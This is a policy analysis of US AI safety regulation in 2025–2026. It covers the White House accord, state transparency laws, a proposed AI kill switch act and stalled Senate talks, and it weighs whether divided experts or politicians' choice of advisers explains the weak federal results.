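Under the coding rule, this counts as voluntary conditional scaling because what the government asks of a company depends on what its model can do. The limits on employees' access restrict a company's own use of a model, which most testing proposals leave alone. But nobody outside the process knows what result would lead officials to object, or what they would do next. The order is also meant to protect American technology from theft by adversaries, so it serves the national-lead program.

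On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole system. The companies should also make sure their models don't unintentionally hack other systems. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

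With Illinois's SB 315, another transparency law, governments adopted at least three more conditional acts in 2026 and still no halt. The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws evidently don't think their laws are enough. Bores and colleagues called the three laws the strongest in the country, but wrote that a coordinated slowdown was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

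### Congress since September

Congress had many draft bills by the summer. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal system for frontier developers that would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. The Institute for Law & AI thought the bill shouldn't pass as written, but that it would be an excellent first step with a narrower freeze and stronger federal powers. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, a bipartisan pair of representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down, suspend or shut down a model that might cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). This would be a form of conditional scaling that includes the final step of shutting a model down.

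The bill with the best prospects was a Senate bill by Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that sources considered it the only viable option before 2027. Stan reported that, besides the power to block unsafe models, the draft contained a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state laws. Thune said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*), but Trump saw no role for Congress in setting them.

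The talks had stopped by the end of the month. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the two parties had not agreed on the bill and that a committee could take it up only after the November election. The accord came out the same day, giving supporters of voluntary rules a reason to wait.

Members of Congress have published more bills since the election. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the new Congress to want heavy regulation but notes that Trump can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so the most likely federal law is one that Trump can accept. His past statements suggest that it would have to appear not to threaten the American lead in AI.

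### What experts can take credit for

Experts have influenced policy most visibly by helping to draft it. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND staff had helped shape the reporting rules in Biden's order. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, one of the most developed versions of conditional scaling. He also supports a halt, and later signed the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047, and Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law.

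In most of these cases a politician had already decided to act and wanted help with the details. SB 1047 is the best test of whether experts can get an unwilling politician to act. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. Several respected AI researchers also opposed it, so the veto did not clearly put industry lobbying ahead of scientific advice.

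Industry doesn't always win. In 2025, technology companies twice failed to get Congress to override state laws. Experts on catastrophic risk don't deserve most of the credit, because state officials and many other advocacy groups also fought the ten-year ban on state laws, and child safety was a large part of the case against it. Companies have done better on issues that few voters follow, such as the shorter review period in the June order.

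American policy changed with the party in power. Biden signed his order in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, after the Republican platform had promised to repeal it. Competition with China explains the tone of American policy better than this change, because China was a rival on both dates. Public opinion does not explain the change well either, since most Americans told pollsters throughout that they wanted AI regulated.

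Incidents fit the timing of events in 2026 better. The June order followed Mythos Preview, and the Kill Switch Act came a few days after the Hugging Face attack. This roughly matches Haas's view that governments turn to specialists after a shock. Experts still mattered because somebody had to find and explain what the models had done, and AI companies' own staff did much of that work.

Jacob Coxon's resignation shows how easy it is to overrate one expert's influence. He probably added urgency to a Senate bill that others had started. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that his warning had largely motivated the bill, but Gold's report, on which that account relies, describes a bill already in progress and lawmakers "jolted awake" by the warning. Companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft two days after he resigned.

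### Divided experts or chosen ones

One explanation for the thin results is that experts asked for different things. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (May 2024), Frazier wrote that the field's effect on AI would depend partly on whether it could focus on a specific agenda. He thought its early efforts, including the 2023 letter calling for a pause, had failed. He also quotes Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who call the field an epistemic community and expect it to remain influential because its members are spread across industry, universities and policy groups. Both views can be right, since a field can have members in all these places without getting the policies it wants.

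The best evidence that division does harm comes from the talks on the Senate bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, relaying the news site Punchbowl, reports that disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. In his June essay, Amodei calls for a government power to block dangerous models, which is compatible with that objection because he wants the power to be narrow. But a senator could easily conclude that the company most associated with safety didn't want the strongest part of a safety bill. Similarly, in 2024 Anthropic asked California to drop most enforcement that would apply before any harm had occurred, and Wiener largely agreed.

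Other evidence suggests that unity wouldn't have been enough. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited. The agenda was specific and widely supported, but the talks stalled less than two weeks later. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises a 2025 bill for compulsory federal testing because the bill takes superintelligence seriously, even though it is milder than MIRI's own treaty. Congress hasn't passed that bill either. Although 98 percent of the experts surveyed in 2023 wanted outside audits before release, no federal law requires them.

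The rival explanation is that governments choose advisers who already agree with them. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to lead a new study. They included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who soon co-wrote a case for "democratic advantage" in AI. Their report favoured transparency, and SB 53 followed it. In Washington, Trump's AI adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, drafted much of the Action Plan. The advisers had changed between Biden's order and Trump's, although the research on AI risk hadn't reversed.

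The administration's choice of advisers seems to explain 2025 better than division among safety experts does, because even a united field would have had little influence on an administration that took its advice from elsewhere. That choice explains 2026 less well. The president who had revoked one reporting system approved a voluntary one seventeen months later, after it became clear that a model could threaten banks and power grids. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the voluntary framework a shift for an administration that began as an AI booster. A shock can therefore make a government listen to people it would once have ignored, though it then tends to adopt the least demanding part of their advice.

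The new Congress will better test the two explanations. Anthropic, OpenAI and supporters of a halt all say they want compulsory testing, so they could in principle back the same bill. If that bill fails because they fight over who may block a release, their division will deserve much of the blame, but if they agree on a text and Trump vetoes it, he will be responsible.
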